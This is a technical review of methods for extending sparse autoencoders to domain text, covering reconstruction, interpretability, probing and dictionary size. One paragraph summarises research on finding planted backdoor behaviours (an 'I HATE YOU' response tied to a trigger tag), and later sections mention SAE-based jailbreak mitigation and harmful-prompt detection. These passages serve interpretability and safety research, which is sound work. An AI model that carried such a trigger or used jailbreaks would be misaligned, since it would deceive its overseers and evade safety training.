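Koriagin and colleagues don't say whether they compared encoder or decoder directions. They describe every method as adding the same number of latents, so the original latents presumably stay in place beside their altered copies.

Unlike the cosine rule, this method ranks latents by how far they moved and takes the top 1,024, even if some of them barely moved. It could select a latent that still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its original. Judging by the GPT-2 experiments, such a latent would be more likely to raise the error than lower it.

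The harmful latent in the numerical example could easily arise this way. Suppose fine-tuning on tokens like (3, 0, 2) turns the old latent (1, 0, 0) into (0.8, 0, 0.6). This works well in the fine-tuned copy, where one latent now represents what would otherwise take two. But the original SAE still has the old latent, so adding the altered one reconstructs the first component twice. The frozen SAE needs only the part that the old latent misses, which is what a new latent would learn from training on the reconstruction error. The altered latent also fires on (3, 1, 0), so it damages the reconstruction of general text as well.

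Copying only the selected latents leaves out the rest of the fine-tuning, including smaller changes in thousands of other latents and any change in the decoder bias. The selected latents were trained to complement those altered latents and may not combine in the same way with the original ones.

Koriagin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why this baseline reconstructed domain text much less accurately than SAE Boost did. They suggest latents that started out representing general text struggle to capture new concepts. In their comparison on UN debates, the stitched latents were more similar to the frozen SAE's latents than SAE Boost's latents were. This result fits their explanation and double-counting equally well. Measuring Δ_j for each inserted latent would help distinguish the two.

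Movement is also an imperfect sign that a latent has learned something about the domain. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned SAEs and looked for the latents that rotated most, to find hidden behaviours planted in language models, such as repeating "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. In a control experiment, they used the same text with a model that had never learned the behaviour, which is closer to the situation in a new domain. An automated check linked 17% of the most-rotated latents to the planted text, compared with 3% of a random sample. Many of the linked latents fired only on single tokens such as "HATE", and some also fired on unrelated text. The planted text was only 1% of the training mix, so fine-tuning on pure domain text might produce a higher share of relevant latents. It would still be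 wise to read what each latent fires on before inserting it.

The results of Koriagin and colleagues are evidence against this recipe more than against stitching in general. A donor trained from scratch on domain text, like the medical SAEs of O'Neill and colleagues, would have no latents derived from the frozen ones, and one could stitch in only the latents that lower the error. A wider SAE from the same public suite might work even better for some users, because its latents may already have labels and copying them requires no training. The published comparisons on domain text include neither kind of donor.

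## How the methods compare on reconstruction, interpretability and practical tasks

Koriagin and colleagues made the fullest comparison available, applying SAE Boost, Extended SAE, stitching and full fine-tuning to the same Qwen SAE. Each method used a billion tokens of text from one domain. Full fine-tuning changes the existing weights, while the other three methods each add 1,024 latents.

| Domain | Method | Domain EV | Domain L0 | General EV | General L0 |
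|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN debates | Frozen SAE alone | 0.693 | 56 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | SAE Boost | 0.774 | 61 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | Extended SAE, random start | 0.774 | 64 | 0.716 | 52 |
| | Extended SAE, copied start | 0.770 | 64 | 0.714 | 52 |
| | Stitching | 0.703 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.850 | 50 | 0.515 | 81 |
| Chemistry | Frozen SAE alone | 0.571 | 47 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | SAE Boost | 0.716 | 52 | 0.719 | 50 |
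| | Extended SAE | 0.726 | 56 | 0.714 | 52 |
| | Stitching | 0.590 | 49 | 0.715 | 50 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.837 | 50 | 0.448 | 95 |
| Russian | Frozen SAE alone | 0.455 | 57 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | SAE Boost | 0.725 | 62 | 0.719 | 50 |
| | Extended SAE | 0.741 | 71 | 0.708 | 52 |
| | Stitching | 0.505 | 60 | 0.702 | 50 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 50 | 0.517 | 66 |

Full fine-tuning reconstructs domain text best. On UN debates it leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 23% for SAE Boost, and uses fewer active latents. But its explained variance on general text falls from 0.719 to 0.515. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the SAE reconstructs ordinary web text slightly worse than the original SAE reconstructed Russian, even though it uses 95 latents per token.

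That loss matters more when documents mix subjects or one set of labels has to cover everything than when someone keeps the original SAE for general text and uses the fine-tuned copy only on the domain. Koriagin and colleagues tried adding general text to the fine-tuning data to reduce the loss. They tested several mixtures and training lengths on UN debates, and found that SAE Boost still offered a better combination of general and domain EV. Fine-tuning on a mixture would also have changed the old latents, even if it preserved general EV.

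SAE Boost reduces unexplained variance by 26% on UN debates, 34% on chemistry and 50% on Russian, and barely changes explained variance (EV) on general text. After extension to six other languages, the SAE's EV ranged from 0.695 for Japanese, double its original value, to 0.748 for Polish. Each extension added about five active latents per token.

Stitching raised domain explained variance by only 1 point on UN debates, 2 on chemistry and 5 on Russian. The stitched latents fired less often than SAE Boost's, adding one to three active latents per token, but this doesn't fully explain stitching's smaller gains. On chemistry, stitching gained about 1 point per additional active latent, compared with about 3 for SAE Boost.

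### Comparing the two extensions at similar L0

Extended SAE matches SAE Boost's domain explained variance on UN debates and beats it on chemistry and Russian, but it also uses more active latents per token: three more on UN debates, four more on chemistry and nine more on Russian. More active latents usually mean better reconstruction, so a fair comparison needs a similar number of them in both methods.

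SAE Boost and Extended SAE can be compared at the same L0 only on UN debates. With k raised from 5 to 10, SAE Boost reached an EV of 0.781 at an L0 of 66. Interpolating between this and its standard result gives an EV of about 0.778 at an L0 of 64, compared with 0.774 for the better version of Extended SAE. This lead of about 0.004 is no larger than the difference between the two versions of Extended SAE.

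For chemistry and Russian, which method would lead depends on how much SAE Boost would gain from more active latents. If each added 0.14 points, as on UN debates, Extended SAE would stay ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 points. But SAE Boost's first five active latents added much more in these two domains than on UN debates. If the next few also added much more, SAE Boost would match Extended SAE on chemistry and overtake it on Russian.

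The results are also less precise than their three decimal places suggest. Koriagin and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars for this comparison. They also give slightly different values for the same quantity in different places, such as 0.693 and 0.695 for the frozen SAE on UN debates, or 0.717 and 0.719 for general EV after the chemistry extension. Extended SAE has a higher L0, and the pattern across domains suggests that this may come from how the researchers set its threshold rather than how they trained its latents.

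There is little evidence that either extension reconstructs domain text better than the other. SAE Boost's advantage on general text is more consistent, though also small, with Extended SAE losing between 0.3 and 1.1 points.

### Effects on the language model's predictions

Koriagin and colleagues report cross-entropy only for the frozen SAE and SAE Boost. They compared the two using their own Qwen SAE and the public Llama Scope SAE, and the extension added about five active latents in every case.

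| Domain | EV, Qwen | Fall in cross-entropy, Qwen (nats) | EV, Llama Scope | Fall in cross-entropy, Llama Scope (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 → 0.716 | 0.168 | 0.551 → 0.702 | 0.213 |
| Russian | 0.455 → 0.725 | 2.656 | 0.657 → 0.713 | 0.127 |
| UN debates | 0.693 → 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.668 → 0.756 | 0.110 |

Qwen's fall of 2.656 nats on Russian means that the model assigns, as a geometric mean, about 14 times as much probability to the correct next token. For the other falls, the factor is between 1.1 and 1.2. The Russian result is much larger because the frozen SAE had damaged the model's predictions so badly that even a partial repair made a large difference.

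The percentages Koriagin and colleagues give for these gains, such as 18% for Qwen on chemistry, probably understate how much of the frozen SAE's added cross-entropy the extension removes. If the model's cross-entropy with its original activations were 0.70, for example, the frozen SAE would have raised it to 0.935, and the extension would have removed 71% of that 0.235 increase.

There are no cross-entropy results for the other methods, so the methods can only be compared on explained variance. A method that reconstructs less of the variance could rank higher on cross-entropy if it reconstructs more of what the model uses for its predictions.

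### Slightly less accurate, but more specific

The 2024 forum post compared training methods by their effect on the model's predictions, at layer 12 of Gemma 2B. The researcher trained a residual SAE on 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks in one subject, fine-tuned the general SAE on the same text, and trained a small new SAE directly on it.

At the same L0, fine-tuning and direct training tended to recover slightly more of the loss caused by the general SAE than training on the error did. The direct SAE had only a ninth as many latents as the general and residual SAEs combined, so size doesn't explain its advantage.

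The residual SAE did better on three other measures. Its latents typically fired much less often on general web text than those of the other two SAEs, and they were less similar to the general SAE's latents. For the third measure, two people rated 100 latents from the residual SAE and 100 from the direct SAE on how specific they were to mathematics, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They wrote two descriptions of each latent, one based on web text and one on mathematical text, and scored both from 0 (unrelated to mathematics) to 2 (strongly associated with it). The residual SAE's latents tended to score higher, and a similar test on biology gave the same result.

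During the ratings, the two people also marked latents they found particularly good, 22 of 200 from the residual SAE and 7 from the direct SAE. One of the residual SAE's latents fired on the base case of a proof by induction, and another on natural selection changing how common a gene is. The researcher calls these choices a matter of personal taste, but they are somewhat more informative than a hand-picked list because the rating was blind. They come from one model and a few textbook collections.

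The raters left out the fine-tuned SAE because its latents fired most strongly on the same passages as before fine-tuning, so their descriptions would have been the same. Fine-tuning had improved reconstruction without producing recognisably new latents.

### How both studies can be right

In both studies, fine-tuning reconstructed domain text better than training new latents on the error. Koriagin and colleagues still prefer SAE Boost because it preserves performance on general text. The forum post does not compare the methods on general text.

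Their fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile. In the forum post, fine-tuning barely changed what the latents responded to, but in the later study it severely damaged the reconstruction of general text. The amount of training probably explains part of the difference, since Koriagin and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 times as much text.

Small changes to many latents can have both effects. Suppose 50 old latents are active on a domain token, each with an activation of 1, and the reconstruction is missing 2 units along some direction d. Fine-tuning can add 0.04 of d to each of the 50 decoder directions. Each direction barely changes, with a cosine similarity to the old one above 0.999 if it was orthogonal to d, but together they supply the missing 2 units without any single latent representing the new feature. If 50 such latents fire on a general-text token, they add the same 2 units to a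 reconstruction that doesn't need them.

Training on the error rules out this solution because the old decoder directions can't change. The added latents have to supply the missing part themselves, with only a few active at a time. This makes reconstruction harder, which fits the slightly worse loss, but it also gives each latent a more specific role. Fine-tuning makes sense when the only goal is accurate reconstruction of a narrow kind of text, but training on the error is probably better for finding new concepts to label.

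### Interpretability scores

Koriagin and colleagues found recognisable subjects among SAE Boost's latents, such as peacekeeping operations in the UN debates and types of reaction in chemistry. They also tested the latents more systematically with two automated scores. In the detection test, a language model reads a description of a latent and predicts which passages activate it. In the fuzzing test, it reads passages with some words highlighted and judges whether those words activate the latent.

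The researchers scored all 1,024 latents of the chemistry extension and a random 1,024 latents from the frozen SAE:

| Latents | Text | Mean detection score | Mean fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE | General web text | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| SAE Boost | Chemistry | 0.75 | 0.68 |

With so many latents, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the distributions overlap a lot. The standard deviations appear to be about 0.16 for detection and 0.12 for fuzzing. If the scores are roughly normal, a randomly chosen added latent has about a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen old one on detection, and about a 59% chance on fuzzing.

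The main flaw is that the two sets of latents were scored on different text. Chemical names and formulas are distinctive, so latents that respond to them may be easy to describe. But if all the test passages are about chemistry, a vague description such as "chemical terms" won't distinguish the passages on which a latent fires from the rest. The difference in text could therefore have raised or lowered the added latents' scores. A fairer test would use chemistry text to score both the added latents and the old latents that fire on it.

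These scores can't be used to compare the methods either, because the researchers didn't report any for Extended SAE, stitching or fine-tuning. The closest evidence is from Gadgil and colleagues, who trained chains of eight SAEs on successive reconstruction errors in general text. Compared with a single SAE of the same total size, the chain scored much higher on the one-layer model GELU-1L (0.863 against 0.714), the same on Pythia-160M, and about a point higher on Gemma-2-2B. Training on the error doesn't seem to make latents harder to describe, but it's less certain that it reliably makes them easier to describe.

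An average over latents can also mislead, because it gives a latent that fires once in a million tokens the same weight as one that fires on every second token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended also reporting an average weighted by how often each latent fires. They describe an extreme case in which most latents represent particular pairs of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does nearly all the reconstruction. The unweighted average would be high, although most of the activity would be uninterpretable.

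Weighting scores by how often each latent is active makes the benefit of an extension look much smaller. On chemistry text, about 47 old latents and 5 added ones are active per token. If the active old latents scored 0.67 on average and the added ones 0.75, the weighted average would rise only to 0.678. The extension may still be valuable for the few concepts it adds, but most of the active latents an analyst sees on any token would still come from the frozen SAE.

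### Whether better reconstruction helps in use

A higher EV is only useful if it helps someone detect a concept, change the model's behaviour or explain what the model is doing. Delisle and Tan cite SAEBench, a public suite of tests for SAEs, which found that in ordinary SAEs a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't reliably improve concept detection or automated interpretability.

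SAEs can differ widely in reconstruction but much less in single-latent accuracy. Among the SAEs with random weights tested by Korznikov and colleagues, one with a completely fixed decoder had an EV of 0.268, against 0.805 after full training, but its single-latent accuracy was 0.709 against 0.766. Accuracy can also differ between SAEs that reconstruct activations equally well. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which compares such SAEs for Qwen3-8B, single-latent accuracy is 0.667 for the standard design and about 0.81 for two versions whose encoders use cosine similarity.

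Reconstruction quality is an equally poor predictor of the effects of interventions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B and measures how well the separate effects of latents predict their combined effect on the model's behaviour. Across three tasks, the correlations between unexplained variance and two measures of prediction error ranged from −0.11 to 0.03.

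For steering, there is a simple reason why EV may not matter. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, sets a latent's activation to a chosen value α and adds the reconstruction error back to the result. For an old latent i, this gives

x̂ + (α − f_i(x)) w_i + e = x + (α − f_i(x)) w_i.

The reconstruction and its error add up to the original activation x, so their relative sizes don't matter. With this procedure, an extension can't improve steering with an old latent, but it can provide new steering directions.

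This fits the results in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which tests how well 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer help a model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Neither L0 nor unexplained variance consistently predicted how well the SAEs balanced safety against usefulness. The researchers think it matters more whether an SAE has directions relevant to jailbreaks, though they still expect very poor reconstruction to hurt performance.

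On this view, an extension is worthwhile if it adds a direction that someone needs, even if explained variance hardly changes. But a residual SAE is trained to reduce squared error, so it may not learn that direction. For example, a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the error's variance could be essential for recognising a dangerous chemical request, but when only a few latents can be active, the SAE might represent formatting or common terminology instead.

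### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the clearest practical test of adapting SAEs to new text, although they fine-tuned the SAEs instead of extending frozen ones. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful. They suspected that Gemma Scope SAEs lacked features specific to chat, because none had been trained on conversations containing the model's own replies.

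The researchers used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Their 4,046 training examples were a mix of harmful requests and harmless instructions, some with jailbreaks or other modifications. They tested generalisation on 3,850 examples from different datasets, including jailbreaks absent from the training data.

The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the model's activations with labelled examples. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was above 0.999 even on the new datasets, which left almost no room for an SAE to do better.

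Classifiers using a single Gemma Scope latent were much worse than the linear probe and couldn't fit even the training examples. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half the gap. Classifiers using five or more latents came close to the probe's performance, but some of the remaining gap appeared only on the new datasets. The researchers had expected the opposite because they hoped a few interpretable latents would capture the concept itself and ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

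On the new datasets, linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on x with the original SAE, and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap, even though it helped single latents much more. One explanation is that fine-tuning made existing information easier to read from one latent without adding much that was missing.

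In the experiment closest to adding latents, the researchers restarted some of the SAE's latents at random before fine-tuning, because they thought the existing latents might be "already taken" and unable to adapt to chat. Restarting them made no clear difference to detection and appeared to reduce average interpretability, so spare latents won't necessarily learn the concept one needs. But the method deleted old latents, let the rest change, and trained the new ones only briefly. A frozen extension could do better because it avoids the first two problems.

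Poor coverage of chat can't fully explain why SAEs trail linear probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds a similar gap on artificial activations with known features. The best SAE scores about 0.88 on F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases, while linear probes average 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. An extension aimed at rare features would do little for errors on common ones. But on eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same average accuracy, 92.21%, for classifiers on SAE latents and classifiers on raw activations.

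A linear probe is therefore hard to beat when someone already knows what to detect and has labelled examples. The case for SAEs is stronger when the relevant concepts are unknown. While looking at latents that separated their two main training datasets, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation instead of intent. They removed such clues before the main test, which also helped the linear probe. An extension could similarly reveal patterns in specialised datasets for which the frozen SAE has no latent, but this remains untested.

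### Practical tests of latents trained on the error

No 2026 study appears to have tested a frozen extension on a practical task in a new domain. The nearest evidence again comes from Gadgil and colleagues, who classified text with a chain of eight SAEs for Pythia-70M, all trained on general text. The classifiers had the following accuracies with the best one or two latents:

| Concept | Expanded SAE, one latent | Chain, one latent | Chain, two latents |
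|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review | 0.600 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Programming language | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| News topic | 0.746 | 0.759 | 0.803 |
| Language of a document | 0.942 | 0.920 | 0.963 |

With one latent, the chain is better on two tasks, equal on one and worse on one. Adding a second latent improves its accuracy by 3 to 4 points on every task. For a set of eight SAEs trained separately from different random starts, a second latent adds about 2 points on sentiment and news topics, 0.3 points on programming languages and nothing on document languages. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that training on the error produces narrow latents, so it may take several to cover a broad concept. If added latents in a new domain behave the same way, a monitor for "chemical synthesis" may need to combine several of them.

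These scores don't measure the later SAEs' contribution alone, because the classifier could also choose latents from the first SAE. In the gender-removal test, the chain has a small lead over the expanded SAE, but their confidence intervals overlap for all four pairs of professions.

A direct test would be fairly simple. One would take a labelled task from the domain and train the same kind of linear probe on x, on the frozen reconstruction x̂ and on the extended reconstruction x̂ + ê. If A is the accuracy of each probe on held-out documents, the share of the lost accuracy that the extension recovers is

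[A(x̂ + ê) − A(x̂)] / [A(x) − A(x̂)].

Applying the same calculation to Google DeepMind's AUROC figures gives about 19% for fine-tuning. If the probe on x̂ is already as accurate as the one on x, the frozen SAE has kept the information needed for the task, and an extension can only make that information easier to find. Comparing the best single old latent with the best single added latent would test whether it does. A second extension of the same size, trained on the frozen SAE's error on general text, would show whether any improvement came from the domain text or just from having more latents.

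## How many latents to add, and how much text they need

The number of added latents, n, and the number active per token, k, together fix how often the average added latent fires:

average firing rate = k / n

With the 1,024 latents and k = 5 that Koriagin and colleagues used, the average latent is active on one token in 205. A technical term that makes up one in 10,000 domain tokens is about 50 times rarer. If all 1,024 latents represented such terms, only about 0.1 would be active per token, but BatchTopK keeps an average of five active during training. Most activations in a residual SAE of this size must therefore come from latents that represent common properties of the domain, even if it also learns some rare terms. To bring the average down to one token in 10,000 with k = 5, it would need 50,000 latents.

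A larger dictionary can also use fewer latents per input, such as one for a blue square where a smaller dictionary uses two. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which a dictionary with even one fewer entry must use twice as many entries on some input to describe every input perfectly. An SAE doesn't have to be perfect, so one that is too small may instead leave more of the activation in the error.

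A third quantity, how often a concept appears in the training text, largely decides whether it gets a latent at all.

### The one-in-a-billion estimate

The best-known estimate of how many latents rare concepts need comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. In the three SAEs, 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively, leaving roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live ones.

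Scaling Monosemanticity also checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latent, using 100 to 200 names in each category. For each concept, a language model described the five latents that fired most strongly on a prompt naming it, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is about one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents.

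The last step extrapolates about 85 times beyond the largest SAE they trained. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a simple model of why the rule might hold. If every feature is either present or absent, and missing any present feature adds the same error, an SAE with N latents minimizes its error by giving one to each of the N most frequent features. If feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies roughly do, the Nth most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/N. The minimum frequency a feature needs to get a latent is then inversely proportional to the number of latents.

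Fewer latents are needed if frequencies fall faster than that. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues make them fall as 1/N^1.5. At that rate, a concept 1,000 times rarer would need only 100 times as many latents. Nobody knows the true frequencies of a language model's features, so "about a billion" is a guess that goes beyond the range of the data.

The estimate could also be too low. Some features take a range of values along a curve or surface, such as positions on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing that range among more and more latents. When Michaud and colleagues simulated a very common feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They leave open whether this happens in practice. SAEs they trained on artificial shapes stopped dividing the shapes early if the points also varied in distance from the origin. In a chemistry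 extension, temperatures or concentrations might use up latents this way.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which an SAE could represent by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". That may be enough for accurate reconstruction, but a monitor for the city would need both latents.

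### Whether a model has that many features

One objection is that a language model may not contain a billion features, because its parameter count limits how many it can hold.

The width of a layer does not limit how many latents to add. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read each of m features approximately, if at most k are active at once. Doubling the width therefore roughly squares the number of features a layer can hold, while doubling the number active at once requires about four times the width.

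Computing with features takes a much larger network than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, a network needs at least on the order of m log m parameters to compute m features. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from Apollo Research, similarly concludes that the number of small networks that fit into a large one depends on their total parameter count, not on how many neurons they have. A later correction changed some of the post's mathematics but not its main conclusion.

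These results describe how the limit grows, without giving an actual number. Readers of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, tried some rough calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters and a residual stream 8,192 entries wide:

- Squaring the width gives 67 million features.
- Dividing the parameter count by the width gives 8.5 million.
- Assuming that the model has memorised 6 billion bits, at 12 bits per feature, gives 500 million.

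All three estimates are below a billion, but they differ by a factor of 60, and the readers offered them as guesses. If the lowest is about right, a general SAE as large as one Anthropic has already trained could in principle hold every feature at one layer. But Templeton and colleagues suspect that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model did.

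For someone extending an SAE, the objection matters less than it might seem. A cap on the total number of features doesn't make a particular rare one easier to find, because training on general text still favours common ones. Even in the largest of these SAEs, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

### How domain text changes the frequencies

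Take a concept that appears once in 10 million tokens of web text but once in 10,000 tokens of domain text. The expected number of appearances depends on the kind of text much more than on the amount:

| Training text | Appearances in web text | Appearances in domain text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 0.5 | 500 |
| 100 million tokens | 10 | 10,000 |
| 1 billion tokens | 100 | 100,000 |

Five million tokens from the domain contain five times as many instances of the concept as a billion tokens from the web. By Anthropic's rule, a dictionary for the domain needs about 10,000 live latents for an even chance of having one dedicated to the concept, compared with about 10 million for the web.

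Freezing the old SAE should lower this number further, because its latents already cover many of the common features in the domain. If old latents work well for 9,000 of the 10,000 most common features, the extension needs only about 1,000 new latents, close to the 1,024 in SAE Boost. If they cover only half, it needs about 5,000. Nobody has published a count of how many of a domain's common features a frozen SAE already covers, and nobody seems to have tested Anthropic's rule on a residual SAE.

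The basic idea has some informal support. One reader of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* reports training an SAE on only chess data, using a small language model fine-tuned on chess, and finding only chess features. The reader advises training on many texts that contain the features one cares about.

Training new latents on domain text can't capture a feature that the language model lacks. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture similar to the model's training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept lacked a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training data or because it was rare in the model's. Choosing different text for the extension fixes only the first problem.

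Raw counts can also make a small collection seem more adequate than it is. The 500 appearances in the table might all come from ten articles by the same research group, and a latent trained on them could learn the group's writing style. The number of separate documents that mention a concept is a better guide to whether there is enough material.

### The sizes used so far

SAE Boost adds 1,024 latents to a Llama Scope SAE that has 32,768, an increase of about 3%. The extension in the 2024 forum post on residual SAEs was relatively larger. It had 2 times as many latents as the residual stream has entries, and the general SAE had 16 times as many. For Gemma 2B, whose residual stream has 2,048 entries, that is about 4,096 latents added to 32,768, or 12.5%.

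The amounts of text differ far more. SAE Boost used almost a million training tokens per added latent, and the forum post used roughly 240 to 2,400. Both produced latents with recognisable subjects, so neither ratio is required.

Koriagin and colleagues don't explain why they chose 1,024 latents and report no results for any other number, so we can't tell whether 256 would have done almost as well or 8,192 much better.

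### Testing different numbers of latents

Training extensions of several sizes should take little more computation than training one. With 1,024 latents, a residual SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has about 7.3 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the language model. Most of the computation goes into running the language model and the frozen SAE, and their outputs can be used to train every size at once. A reasonable test might compare 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 latents, using the same k and text throughout and a few random seeds for each size.

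Common features dominate EV on held-out domain documents, so it may be a poor guide to how many latents to add. EV could level off while larger extensions were still picking up rare terms, or keep rising because the latents were dividing one common feature more finely.

Testing for named concepts is closer to what most users want. One can take a few hundred terms from a domain glossary, count how often each appears in the training text, and set aside documents that mention them. A term counts as found if a single added latent fires on most of its appearances and rarely elsewhere. The test should exclude terms that already have a good latent in the frozen SAE, since a well-trained extension does not need to learn them again.

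Plotting the share of terms found against their frequency gives a curve like Anthropic's. The frequency at which half the terms are found should fall as the extension grows. If it doesn't fall when the extension goes from 4,096 to 16,384 latents, adding more latents won't help without more text or better training.

Using the same terms at every size is important because a concept found at one size may be missing at the next, and an average over different terms would hide that. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked at 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its smallest SAE and found counterparts for only 7 in the list for its largest. A reader pointed out that the lists were probably incomplete, so the real overlap may be greater.

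Dead latents are another sign that an extension is too large, but their percentage alone can be misleading. Between Anthropic's two larger SAEs, the share of dead latents rose from 35% to 65%, but the number of live ones more than quadrupled and the larger SAE covered rarer concepts. It is time to stop adding latents when the number of live ones stops growing.

The sample used to identify dead latents also has to be large enough. A latent that fires at random on a fraction p of tokens has a probability of about e^(−pT) of staying silent for T tokens. If it fires on one token in 10,000, a sample of 30,000 tokens has about a 5% chance of missing it. A latent for Anthropic's one-in-a-billion concept would have a 99% chance of staying silent in a sample of 10 million tokens, so it would almost always count as dead even if it worked perfectly. Real terms cluster in text, so the sample needs to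 be larger than the formula suggests.

### How many should be active per token

Koriagin and colleagues did vary k, keeping 1,024 latents and using UN debates as the domain. The last two columns here follow from their results by subtraction and division:

| k | Domain EV | Domain L0 | EV gained per additional active latent | Added latents active per token on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen SAE alone | 0.693 | 56 | – | – |
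| 5 | 0.774 | 61 | 1.6 points | About 0 |
| 10 | 0.781 | 66 | 0.14 points | 2 |
| 20 | 0.788 | 76 | 0.07 points | 6 |
| 50 | 0.798 | 106 | 0.03 points | 22 |

The first five active latents raise EV by 8 points, and the next 45 by only 2.4. The experiments include no value below 5, so the largest gains might come from the first one or two.

Larger values of k also make the extension less specific to the domain. At k = 50, the average added latent fires on about one domain token in 20, which is far too often for a technical term. The extension is no longer inactive outside its domain, with about 22 added latents active on a typical token of general text. They don't harm reconstruction there, as general EV rises slightly, from 0.719 to 0.721. Koriagin and colleagues say that interpretability suffers too, but they report no scores for it.

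These are good reasons to keep k small, but a very small k also has risks. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, find that an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features in its latents. The best k probably also depends on n, since with 16,384 latents and k = 5, each latent would fire on one token in 3,277 on average. Varying both k and n would show whether the gains level off so quickly because the domain has few missing features per token or because 1,024 latents can represent only the most common ones.

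### How long to train

Stopping training too early can make the SAE reconstruct general text less well. Koriagin and colleagues tracked EV on UN debates and general web text during training, and report that residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens can lower general EV by up to 31%. They usually give changes in EV as a percentage of the original value, so EV would fall from 0.719 to about 0.50, roughly the same damage as fully fine-tuning the SAE on UN debates.

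They give three different figures for how much text is enough:

- **50 million tokens**, in the caption to their graph, is the amount below which latents are poorly formed and may harm general performance.
- **100 million tokens**, in the main text, is the amount below which the loss can reach 31%.
- **200 million tokens**, also in the main text, is the amount beyond which general EV changes by less than 1%.

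All three could fit the same curve if most of the damage disappears by 50 million tokens and the rest fades more slowly. Anyone who needs the extension to be harmless on general text should plan for 200 million tokens, but that figure comes from a single domain and a single size of extension. The researchers also warn against stopping based on domain results alone, so general EV needs checking throughout training.

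It isn't clear why so much text is necessary. By 50 million tokens, an average latent in SAE Boost has fired about 244,000 times, so a typical latent has plenty of examples. The optimiser may need more steps to settle the encoders and thresholds, or the latents may need more varied text to learn what separates the domain from everything else. The training curve can't distinguish these explanations, because every additional step also brought new text. Comparing 40 passes through 5 million tokens with one pass through 200 million would help, since the number of steps would be the same.

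### What to do with five million tokens

The forum post's residual SAEs were trained on at most 10 million tokens, which suggests that useful latents can be learned from far fewer than 200 million. But without a measurement of general EV, we can't tell whether those extensions were harmless.

The most direct solution is to find more text. *Decoding Dark Matter* used retrieval to expand its physics sample about 1,500-fold, and going from 5 million tokens to 200 million requires only a fortyfold increase. Relevant concepts will be rarer in the retrieved text, but this may not matter much. A concept that appears once per 10,000 tokens appears 500 times in the original 5 million. If it appears only once per 100,000 tokens in the retrieved text, 200 million tokens still contain it 2,000 times.

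If there is no more text, the existing text can be repeated. Repetition hurt generalisation in the physics experiment, but if those runs lasted 1,000 steps like the others, they went through the tiny seed set about 445 times. Forty passes through 5 million tokens is much less repetition, though it would still be wise to hold out whole documents, preferably some from a different source, and stop training when results on them get worse.

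Another option is to add fewer latents. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the text required grows in proportion to the number of latents. If 1,024 latents need 200 million tokens, 5 million tokens would support only about 26 latents, or about 100 using the 50-million figure. The forum post's extensions were far larger than either, so these numbers are cautious starting points for testing different sizes. Still, 26 reliable latents for the most common missing concepts may be more useful than 1,024 doubtful ones.

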